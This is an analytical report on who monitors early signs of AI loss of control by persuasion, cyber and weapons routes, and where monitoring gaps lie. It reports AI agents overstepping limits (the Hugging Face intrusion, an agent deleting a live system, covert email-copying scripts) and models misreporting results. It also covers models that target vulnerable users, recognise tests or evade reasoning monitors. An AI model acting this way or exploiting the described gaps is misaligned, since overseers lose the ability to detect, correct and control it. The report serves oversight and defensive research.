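# Who monitors the early signs of persuasion-led, cyber-led and weapons-led AI threats, and where the gaps are

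## The three routes, their early signs, and five questions for judging whether anyone is watching

An AI system is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, defines the word in roughly this way and attributes misalignment to training, whose results developers cannot fully predict. Developers sometimes reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but the answers did not improve. A system can also learn the wrong thing from a sound reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system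 can fail in these ways without being conscious or malicious.

Most misalignment is a nuisance. The larger worry is loss of control, when people can no longer constrain or correct an AI system that acts outside its authorised limits. In September 2026, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI similarly described it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Experts disagree about how likely a severe case is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The sceptics' case therefore depends partly on monitoring, and it is possible to check who does it.

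People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone could be enough, and the *International AI Safety Report* sets aside a "passive" form in which people rely too heavily on AI for important decisions. The concern here is AI systems that seek power, which neither case requires.

### Three routes to power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists capabilities that raise the potential for mass harm, including persuasion, cyber-offence, and the development and acquisition of weapons. It gives misaligned AI as one possible cause of such harm, along with malicious people and plain failure. A misaligned system that sought power could use persuasion, hacking or weapons as its main means of getting it, so this report treats each as a separate route. Other capabilities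 on the list, such as deception and awareness of being tested, would help a system on any of these routes.

On the cyber-led route, the system might break into computers to get money, machines to run on, or a copy of itself beyond its operators' reach. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, in September 2026. He said that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This is one executive's forecast, so it is limited evidence.

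In the weapons-led route, the system could use or threaten to use a biological, chemical or other weapon. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a consensus statement from April 2026 in which experts warned that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. That warning is about human misuse and applies only partly to a misaligned system, which might already have the expertise. But such a system has no hands, so it would have to order materials, hire a laboratory or find a willing person, and those steps leave records.

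The persuasion-led route works through what people believe and decide. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) defines one part of it, "persuasion undermining control", as communication by an AI that may influence human decisions in a way that compromises how people develop, contain, oversee or govern AI systems. The paper focuses on people who hold particular posts and leaves persuasion of the mass public to social scientists. The persuasion-led route includes both. The paper also argues that the subject has had so little study because AI safety researchers tend to look for technical sabotage and to treat the human overseer as reliable, social scientists study persuasion in settings such as elections, and cybersecurity research on confidence tricks has assumed a human trickster.

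A real attempt could mix the three routes. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, an agent used invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, so it was using persuasion to help with a break-in. Each route is named only for the means that an attempt relies on most.

### Nine precursors

A precursor is an observable event or pattern that would tend to appear before a route succeeds. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear consensus on the best warning signs and thought this hampered early detection by developers and governments. No agreed list exists, so the nine precursors below are a selection. Each would probably leave a trace in records that some organisation keeps, or could keep, as part of its normal work.

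| Route | Precursor | Likely holders of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-led | An agent acts outside its authorised scope on real systems | The agent's operator; the owner of the system it enters |
| Cyber-led | Accounts or computing power appear that nobody can explain | Cloud, email and telephone companies |
| Cyber-led | A person or an AI steals or copies model weights | The developer; its hosting company |
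| Weapons-led | A model gives weapons-relevant help | Whoever runs the model |
| Weapons-led | A customer places a suspicious order for made-to-order DNA or RNA | Synthesis companies |
| Weapons-led | An intermediary buys materials or laboratory services for a hidden client | Suppliers, contract laboratories, banks |
| Persuasion-led | AI-run accounts shift public opinion | Social media platforms |
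| Persuasion-led | An AI manipulates or recruits individuals in private conversation | Chatbot companies, messaging services |
| Persuasion-led | An AI puts pressure on people in key posts | Their employers; the people themselves |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model out of its developer's sight. Unexplained accounts matter because an AI system needs somewhere to run if it is to persist. Early in 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. Identity checks vary, however. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that in an evaluation run Anthropic later disclosed, an agent could not find the money for a phone number and completed its registration with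 a free email provider instead.

Private manipulation may be the hardest of the nine to see. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a longer report from the same think tank, describes experiments in which models learned to identify and target vulnerable users, even when only two per cent of users were vulnerable. The models behaved properly with everyone else, so a reviewer who samples ordinary conversations would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

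Every precursor has possible explanations that are innocent or involve only humans. A careless student can place an odd DNA order, and thieves steal computing power without AI. Most early signs would also be small. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "deviation" for events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall short of the severity and persistence that US agencies use to define a national-level event. An organisation set up to handle national emergencies may have no reason to look at such small events.

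### Indicators and indications

During the Cold War, intelligence services wanted to know about missile launches and troop movements before they happened. They wrote down in advance what preparations would look like, then checked whether any were taking place. This method is called indications and warning, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply it to AI.

It depends on distinguishing indicators from indications. An indicator is a theoretical behaviour that could signal movement towards loss of control if an AI system showed it. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring. For example, the possibility that a misaligned agent might open accounts for itself is an indicator, while a log showing an agent opening one with a known company on a known date is an indication.

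The nine precursors are indicators in this sense until somebody documents a case. The seven indicators that the Institute for Security and Technology proposes describe a model's conduct, such as scheming and deception, while the precursors describe where such conduct shows up in somebody's records. For example, what the institute calls unauthorised resource acquisition might appear as an unexplained cloud account or as a purchase through an intermediary, and a different company would hold the evidence in each case.

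In the institute's definition, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count laboratory findings as indications, alongside incidents in deployed products. A laboratory result shows that a system can do something under conditions a researcher arranged. That is good reason to start monitoring for it, but it does not show that anyone is doing so, or that it has happened outside the laboratory. A clean laboratory result is also weak evidence that the records elsewhere are clean, because models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour to suit, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out.

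### The coverage test

A data holder is an organisation whose records would show a precursor, whether or not it looks for one. A watcher is an organisation that searches data for that precursor as part of its work. The coverage test, devised for this reference, consists of five questions about each precursor. No government or standards body has adopted it.

1. Does anyone hold the data?
2. Does anyone search it for this particular sign?
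3. Can the AI itself be the suspect?
4. May the searcher pass a finding on, or must it?
5. Does a recipient compare the finding with evidence from other routes?

A "no" to any one question is a coverage gap. The questions are separate because an organisation that does well on four of them can still miss the sign if it fails the fifth.

Data can be missing altogether or exist in only one place. When somebody runs a freely downloadable model on their own hardware, the developer has no log of the conversation, and Somani and colleagues single out such models as hard to detect threats from. The Hindustan Times reported that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Because the scripts never ran, there was nothing for anyone outside the company to find.

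Searching data takes work beyond holding it. Anthropic had evaluation logs dating from April 2026 that recorded its models inside other organisations' systems, but it found those records only when it reviewed 141,006 runs in July. The company was a data holder throughout and became a watcher for this sign only with that review.

The third question, about the suspect, is easy to overlook. Fraud teams, police forces and platform investigators sort what they find by who did it, and their categories are people, companies and states. If "an AI system acting for itself" is not one of the categories, an investigator who has the right evidence will file it under something else. Being aware of the possibility is not enough. After a run of technology failures in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary relayed an unnamed contact's belief that "SI", or superintelligence, could be responsible,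 but also said he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. International Business Times UK reported that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A useful "yes" to the third question means that investigators can name an AI system as the suspect and have some way of ruling it out.

Findings then have to reach other people. Privacy law or a contract may forbid a company to share what it has found, and where sharing is lawful but optional, a company may keep an embarrassing discovery to itself. The question is worded "may or must" because a duty to share leads to very different reporting than permission does.

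The last question matters most for an attempt that combines routes. A rented server, an odd laboratory order and a flattering correspondent are each unremarkable on their own. They become alarming when somebody learns that one system is behind all of them, which requires seeing evidence from more than one route.

The fix depends on which question fails. Missing data requires new record-keeping. If nobody searches the data, the fix is more staff and money. If AI is not listed as a possible suspect, a new category on a form may be almost enough. Blocked sharing usually requires a change in the law. Five answers of "yes" show that somebody is looking but do not show how well they do it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

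### A bank account with nobody behind it

An imaginary example shows how the questions work together. Suppose an AI agent hires a freelancer online. The freelancer opens a current account at a bank in his own name, shows his passport, and hands over the login. The agent earns money from small programming jobs and uses it to rent servers and, some months later, to pay a contract laboratory.

The bank holds the data, including the passport copy, the date and recipient of every payment, and the time of every login. It also searches the data thoroughly every day for signs of money laundering, such as sums split to stay under a reporting limit or money that arrives and leaves within hours. These searches don't flag the agent, because its income is honestly earned and its payments go to registered companies. The bank fails the second question because it is searching for a different sign.

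Now suppose the logins come at such even intervals through the night that an analyst opens a file. She asks whether the freelancer is fronting for somebody, is the victim of a fraud, or is a "mule" who moves money for a gang. Each of these explanations assumes that a person is running the account, so she would not notice that the account belongs to a program in every sense except the legal one.

If she suspects a crime, the law usually requires her to report it to the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports. If she sees only an oddity, she has no such duty, and customer confidentiality discourages her from calling the laboratory to ask what it sold. So the fourth answer is "yes" for laundering and close to "no" for the sign that matters. If she files a report anyway, the unit will compare it with other financial reports and perhaps police files. But the laboratory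 has the order, and a technology company has the conversation in which the agent recruited the freelancer. Nobody combines the report, the order and the conversation, even though the bank has done everything its regulators require.

### What public sources cannot settle

An audit of this kind tends to go wrong in two ways, and the errors run in opposite directions.

One mistake is to assume that an organisation is watching for a threat because it holds the relevant data. The bank shows how easy this mistake is to make, since an organisation with enormous records and a large compliance department appears to be watching, and its general statements about monitoring strengthen that impression. The remedy is to ask for evidence that it searches for the particular precursor, such as a named team, a published finding or a category in a reporting form. Much of that evidence will come from the organisation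 itself. Somani and colleagues observed in 2025 that detection rested on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators, so a company's claim to be watching is often the only evidence that it is.

The other error is to conclude that no watcher exists because no public one was found. Outsiders cannot see classified work, and there is some reason to expect it here because the method of indications and warning came from the intelligence services. An agency that had drawn up a list of signs for AI would have good reason not to publish it. Open research may also be thinnest where secret work is most likely. Levy and colleagues developed their scenarios for AI laboratories and left out military and critical infrastructure settings, partly because they thought institutions closer to those fields were better placed to handle them. An outsider cannot readily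 find out whether those institutions have taken up the work.

Public sources can therefore prove that a watcher exists but can never fully rule one out. Budget documents, legislative testimony and job advertisements sometimes reduce the doubt. Where they mention no watcher, the entry should read "no public watcher found", with the date of the search. A hidden watcher is still quite possible for cyber intrusion and weapons, where intelligence agencies have long-standing missions. It is less likely where the evidence consists of private conversations on a company's servers, because a secret programme would still need some way to access them.

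## Checking the AI developers: what their logs show and which risks they track

Many of those servers belong to AI developers and hold more than private conversations. A developer that runs a model for its customers may find a request for help breaking into a computer system, a question about growing a pathogen and a batch of fake political comments in the same set of records. It makes sense to start an audit with developers because they can see some evidence on all three routes, while most other institutions see evidence on only one.

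### What the logs contain and who reads them

When a customer uses a model on a developer's computers, the developer can record the prompt, the reply and any tool calls, which are the commands a model issues to search the web, run code or operate another program. The developer usually also knows the account's email address, payment details and network address, and it can store a flag each time a safety filter is triggered. How much it keeps varies, and under some business customers' contracts it stores almost nothing after sending the reply.

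Software does most of the reading of prompts and replies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers. Fast classifiers, programs trained to recognise a particular kind of content, screen prompts and replies as they are sent. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically review the accumulated logs. Staff then sort real incidents from false alarms. Automation misses a good deal. The paper cites Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people had reported 38.3 per cent of incidents at AI cloud services. Many of those incidents were probably ordinary faults, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often monitors would miss a hostile model.

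Abuse teams use these records to investigate customers, including scammers, hackers and propagandists. Other teams use them to monitor the company's own agents, meaning models that researchers are training or testing and models that employees use for their work. Developers also count conversations in which users seem distressed or too reliant on a chatbot, but these counts are meant to find harm to users and would detect a model seeking power only by chance.

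A developer's published policies are a poor guide to how much it monitors its users. Sidhu and colleagues compared the policies of eleven developers and found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's, yet Anthropic's abuse team ran one of the best-known investigations of this kind.

### A spying campaign in the logs

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations, and contacted the authorities. In November it published a report attributing the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a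 few.

From the logs, Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. At peak activity the model made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human hacker could match. It also exaggerated its results and sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic's report contained no technical traces they could check, so most of this rests on the company's word.

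The case is good evidence that a developer can detect a cyber-led precursor from its own records, but weaker evidence that it would recognise a misaligned AI. Anthropic looked for the people behind the accounts and, as far as anyone knows, correctly found them. A campaign with no people behind it would have produced a very similar log, differing mainly at those few decision points. An investigator would have to notice that no person was making the decisions. This is hard because software can send instructions too, and many honest customers run models through automated programs.

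### Whom the threat reports accuse

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, and in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) it counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported. Its cases from 2026 give a fair idea of what its abuse team looks for:

- *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, contains eight case studies. Three are scams, four are covert influence operations and one carries the label "virtual targeting".
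- In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One posted comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices.
- August brought a Cambodian scam operation, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes, and a Russian campaign built around a fake Israeli think tank, the subject of *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).
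- *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, from October, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

The fourteen cases consist of nine influence operations, four scams and one case of virtual targeting. Most involve persuasion, and none is primarily about a weapon. In every case the suspects are people, whether criminals, commercial operators or groups with apparent links to a state.

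Anthropic and Google have published more about hacking. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2025 on malware that queries a language model while it runs. They group much of their material by the country behind it, usually China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. An AI acting for itself would not fit under any of those headings. Weapons cases are scarce in these reports too, although a developer that found one would have good reason to tell only the police.

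The October Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", shows why a fixed assumption about the suspect matters. The operators invented a research centre and used it to recruit people in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, these employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The campaign probably prompted public comments by politicians in several countries. OpenAI learned much about it from internal reports the operators had written with ChatGPT, some of which claimed credit for events the operators had nothing to do with.

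In principle, an AI system could run a similar operation. It would need a plausible persona, money and local staff who did not ask too many questions, and those staff could tell investigators just as little. OpenAI traced the accounts to Russia without publicly identifying the ultimate operators. This is normal in such work and usually does no harm, because all the remaining candidates are human. If an AI system were also a candidate, tracing the accounts to Russia might reveal only where it had rented a server.

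Developers do name models as suspects, but in incident reports rather than threat reports. In its accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI identifies its own agents as the intruders. Anthropic does the same in its disclosure about its evaluation logs. Neither kind of report covers an unsupervised AI working through an ordinary customer account, and that case remains untested.

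Abuse teams may already have some of the tools to find an AI that uses many accounts. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI acts each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it links to attempts to copy its models' abilities. Searching at that scale means looking for patterns across accounts, and an AI with many accounts might leave similar ones. So far this search, too, has led to companies and people. OpenAI attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and to people connected with another, Moonshot AI.

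### Which risks the safety frameworks track

Each of the five developers below has published a frontier safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and commits the company to certain steps when a model reaches them. A developer usually tests its models for the capabilities its framework lists, but does not necessarily search its logs for them. The frameworks therefore show which threats a company has thought about in advance, but applying the coverage test requires other evidence too.

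OpenAI uses two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company's own view of the most severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union. The other four documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*.

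| Developer and version | Cyber | Weapons | Persuasion | The model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Tracked | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | No category | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy and undermining safeguards under research |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Three tiers | Three tiers | Named, but without tiers | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
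| Anthropic, February 2026 | Tested, no formal threshold | Chemical and biological thresholds | None found | Sabotage and automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Exploratory levels |
| Meta, 2025 | Threshold | Chemical and biological thresholds | None found | None found |
| xAI, August 2025 | Covered | Covered | No separate category | Covered, partly through tests of honesty |

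Companies revise these policies often, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have changed theirs since the 2025 versions shown. All five companies cover weapons and at least test for cyber capabilities, but most do not cover persuasion.

Persuasion was one of four categories that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its framework, from December 2023. The version of 15 April 2025 dropped it from the tracked categories and does not list it as an area for research. When OpenAI announced the change, it said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its terms of use, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

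That statement is clearer about where the work went than about why it moved, but the criteria in the new version suggest a reason. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021 without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits these criteria poorly because its effects tend to be gradual and hard to measure, and governments were spreading propaganda long before 2021.

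Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level in September 2025 for models that, if misused, could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. The wording still assumes that a human is misusing the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI brought persuasion back into its documents under the name "harmful manipulation". It calls its approach exploratory, sets no tiers and does not yet estimate the severity or probability of harm as it does for the other categories. OpenAI probably made the change more because of the law than because it had changed its mind, since the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It announced a rewrite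 of that framework in August 2026, so its position on persuasion may change again.

OpenAI reasonably defends this approach by arguing that monitoring after release addresses risks such as influence operations better than testing before release. An influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and timing, none of which a laboratory test reproduces well, and the threat reports show that the monitoring exists. But the argument is strongest for misuse by people. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Its loss-of-control category covers a model that evades its controls or acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. If a model politely persuades an engineer, with bad arguments, that a safeguard is unnecessary, that is neither a coordinated campaign nor one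 of the listed crimes, and it is debatable whether the model has "evaded" a control that a human chose to remove.

Cyber gets much firmer treatment because it affects the monitoring of all three routes. OpenAI warned in the *Preparedness Framework* that a capable enough model might get past the company's monitoring and so damage its ability to track every other risk. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even during development.

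### Watching their own agents

When a developer monitors a model that it is still training, there is no customer to suspect, so the model is the obvious suspect. But in July 2026, monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) by Constantin, a reporter at The Next Web. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

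OpenAI set out its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In the new monitoring system, classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, reasoning and actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that the system adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, and that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at or above the level of one called Sol.

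This is a real improvement, and the cost suggests that OpenAI takes it seriously. But the rule applies only once a model reaches a given level of capability, so it relies on OpenAI to judge correctly how capable a model is, which it failed to do before July.

A further incident on 20 September led to more changes. A model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, also describes how OpenAI monitors the models its employees use. These models may have access to the internet, internal messages and company code. The monitoring concentrates on data leaks,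 attempts to get around security limits and the sending of sensitive information to unauthorised places.

Much less is public about the other four. Google DeepMind has said it may add automated monitoring of a model's reasoning once the model becomes capable enough to undermine human control, and Anthropic has described its review of old evaluation logs. xAI promises real-time monitoring and puts much of its stated emphasis on bad actors among its users. Sidhu and colleagues found no clear commitment in Meta's policy to any of the monitoring practices they compared. They looked only at what companies publish, so Meta may do more than it says.

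Until recently, nearly all of this rested on the developers' own statements. OpenAI took a step towards outside checking on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Their findings should be better evidence than any framework. Their task will be difficult, because OpenAI's own tiers for loss of control include models that can reliably evade monitoring of their reasoning. At the highest tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that a model is escaping human control, so a log that showed no problems would be little evidence that the model was under control.

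### Models that leave the developer no log

Everything so far applies to models that run on computers the developer controls. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have also released "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Once someone runs a copy on their own hardware, the developer has no log of its use, no account to ban and no way to recall it. The developer can install filters before release, but whoever runs the copy can remove them.

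When a developer has no log of how its model was used, another company may have one. Google's November 2025 report describes a program that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The program got its instructions through Hugging Face from Qwen, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba would have had no log of those requests, but the service that ran the model could have had one. If someone runs a model on rented hardware, the cloud company can see their payments and use of computing power, but normally not the conversations. If they run it on their own hardware, there may be no outside record until the model connects to an outside system.

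This matters for misalignment as well as misuse. If an open-weight model began to act against its owner's wishes, only the owner would be in a position to notice, and the owner may not be paying attention. Monitoring hosted models does not fill the gap, because an operation can split its work across several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model, so each company could see only part of the work. An operator could do the incriminating part on an open model and send a hosted one only requests that look harmless.

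Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's output, could help trace text or images to their source. Of the eleven developers that Sidhu and colleagues compared, only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly commit to tracing output in this way or a similar one, and none of the five in the table above does. Watermarks would do little about a DNA order or a computer break-in. For open-weight models, testing before release is the developer's last good chance to find a problem. After release, the signs have to come from other institutions' records.

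### How the developers score

The coverage test gives these results for hosted models, on public evidence up to November 2026.

| Question | Cyber-led | Weapons-led | Persuasion-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer hold the data? | Yes | Yes for conversations, no for purchases | Yes for conversations, no for their effects |
| Does it search for this sign? | Yes for customers; unevenly for its own agents | Yes, mostly through filters | Yes for influence operations and scams; none found for pressure on key staff |
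| Can the AI be the suspect? | Yes for its own agents; none found for customer accounts | None found | None found |
| May or must it pass findings on? | May, and sometimes must | May, and sometimes must | May, and sometimes must |
| Does a recipient compare routes? | None found | None found | None found |

For an open-weight model on private hardware the first answer is "no" on every route, and the other questions hardly arise.

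OpenAI shared information about both of its October cases with the authorities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, but what the authorities did with it is not public. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 experts what AI security most needed. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance, which suggests that current arrangements are limited. One incident plan at OpenAI covers automated alerts, employees' concerns, users' complaints and press reports, so a developer could compare the persuasion, cyber and weapons routes itself, though only for its own models.

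The monitoring gap that would be easiest to close is pressure from AI models on people in key posts. Some of the most important of these people work for the developers, and they talk to the models all day on systems their employer already monitors. OpenAI's stated priorities for that monitoring are security limits and data leaks. It could also search its existing logs for models that lobby employees about how the models are overseen.

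## Checking the cyber route: emergency response teams, cloud providers and the US vulnerability clearinghouse

An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers leaves traces there as well as in its developer's logs. Companies and governments have spent nearly four decades building ways to find such traces and warn one another about them. A search for human intruders will often find an AI intruder too, though the people who find it may not realise that it is an AI.

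### From a strange login to an alert

A CERT, or computer emergency response team, collects reports of cyber incidents and coordinates the response. The first, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, began work in 1988, and most countries now have a national team. Procedures differ, but a report generally moves through five steps:

1. Somebody notices something wrong. It may be the victim's own staff, a software vendor, or a stranger who finds stolen data for sale.
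2. The victim investigates, often with a hired forensic company, to find out which machines the intruder reached and how to shut the intruder out.
3. The victim reports to the national team, giving times, affected systems, damage, and technical traces such as network addresses and malicious files. The law compels some victims to do this, while others choose to.
4. Analysts at the CERT rank the report by severity and check whether the same addresses, files or methods appear in other reports.
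5. The CERT warns other likely targets, privately or in a public alert.

In November 2026, the US Treasury began responding to a breach of some systems at its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the unit that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. According to The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*, the Treasury took some systems offline and called in the FBI, outside forensic examiners and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian agency for cyber defence.

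At the second step or the fourth, investigators could ask whether an AI was acting on its own. A forensic examiner has the fullest record of what the intruder did, in what order and how fast. An analyst at the CERT has less detail but sees many victims, and might notice that a single operator who never seems to rest is behind several break-ins. But neither needs to know who got in to fix the flaw, reset the passwords and warn other organisations. Police and intelligence agencies care more about identity, but they often arrive later and will probably start by looking for a person.

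*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) suggests what an examiner could look for to spot a rogue AI. It draws on interviews with 14 practitioners from fields such as AI security, cyber defence and open-source intelligence (intelligence work that uses publicly available information). The interviewees favoured two signs. One is over-thoroughness, where the suspect does far more than the task needs. The other is a mismatch between means and ends, such as using techniques worthy of a state for something trivial. The paper gives little weight to round-the-clock or faster-than-human activity, because it is easy to mimic. The hacking campaign that Anthropic found in 2025 shows why speed is a poor guide, since it ran at several requests a second while people were directing it. Nobody has yet tested the two favoured signs on a confirmed case of lost control.

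So far, investigators seem to think of AI mainly as a tool for hackers. In another breach in November 2026, intruders entered a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to collect public information. The Post Millennial, citing the New York Times, reports that investigators believed hackers may have used an AI tool called ARTEX. They may well be right, but once investigators have recorded an AI as the hackers' tool, they have little reason to check whether any hackers were involved.

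### No category for an AI intruder

Response teams sort incidents into shared categories so that they can compare cases. Three widely used schemes show where an AI intruder would end up, at least in the versions in use in 2025:

- European teams use the Reference Security Incident Taxonomy, which sorts incidents by what happened, for example intrusion, fraud or an outage. It has no heading for who did it.
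- VERIS, the vocabulary behind the telecoms company Verizon's yearly report on data breaches, does record the actor. The main choices are external, internal and partner.
- STIX, a format for exchanging information about threats, defines threat actors as individuals, groups or organisations. Its suggested types include activists, criminals and nation states, as well as "unknown".

An analyst would probably record an AI acting for itself as "unknown", or under its owner's name. STIX lets users add their own types, so a team could add one for AI suspects now, but other teams would not know to search for it until they had agreed on the label.

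In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. It deals mainly with attacks on AI systems, so it is more useful to a company whose chatbot a hacker has taken over than to one whose systems a rogue AI agent has broken into.

Some cases would not look like intrusions. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident from December 2025 in which a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was given a routine bug to fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent was apparently using access it already had, so there was no break-in to report, and a European team could have filed the case as an ordinary outage. The paper uses the term "institutional compromise" for cases where an organisation deploys an AI legitimately and the AI goes beyond what its operators intended.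 It recommends looking for these cases before escaped agents, because AI systems already have the abilities involved. CERTs are poorly placed to help, since they depend on a victim who thinks something hostile has happened.

### How much the agencies can handle

CISA has lost nearly a third of its workforce, or almost 1,000 people, since January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). It is now hiring again, and the White House said on 25 November 2026 that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House did not say how large the workforce would then be. Recruitment has been slow, and in September about 250 prospective staff were waiting for security clearances, according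 to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

Meanwhile the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and remove about 867 posts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Some of those posts may be vacant, so the two plans do not necessarily contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how large CISA will be in a year.

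Headcounts do not show which work has stopped, and in August several members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to find out. Most of the public evidence of lost or threatened work concerns the last step in the chain, warning those at risk. Greig reports the departure of David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that notified organisations about ransomware. At a Senate hearing in November, Senator Elissa Slotkin said that the proposed cuts would fall on programmes that alert utilities and states. She said CISA had used them in July to brief states about a threat to water systems. If CISA drops this work, the next target might not be warned in time, even if analysts correctly connect two intrusions.

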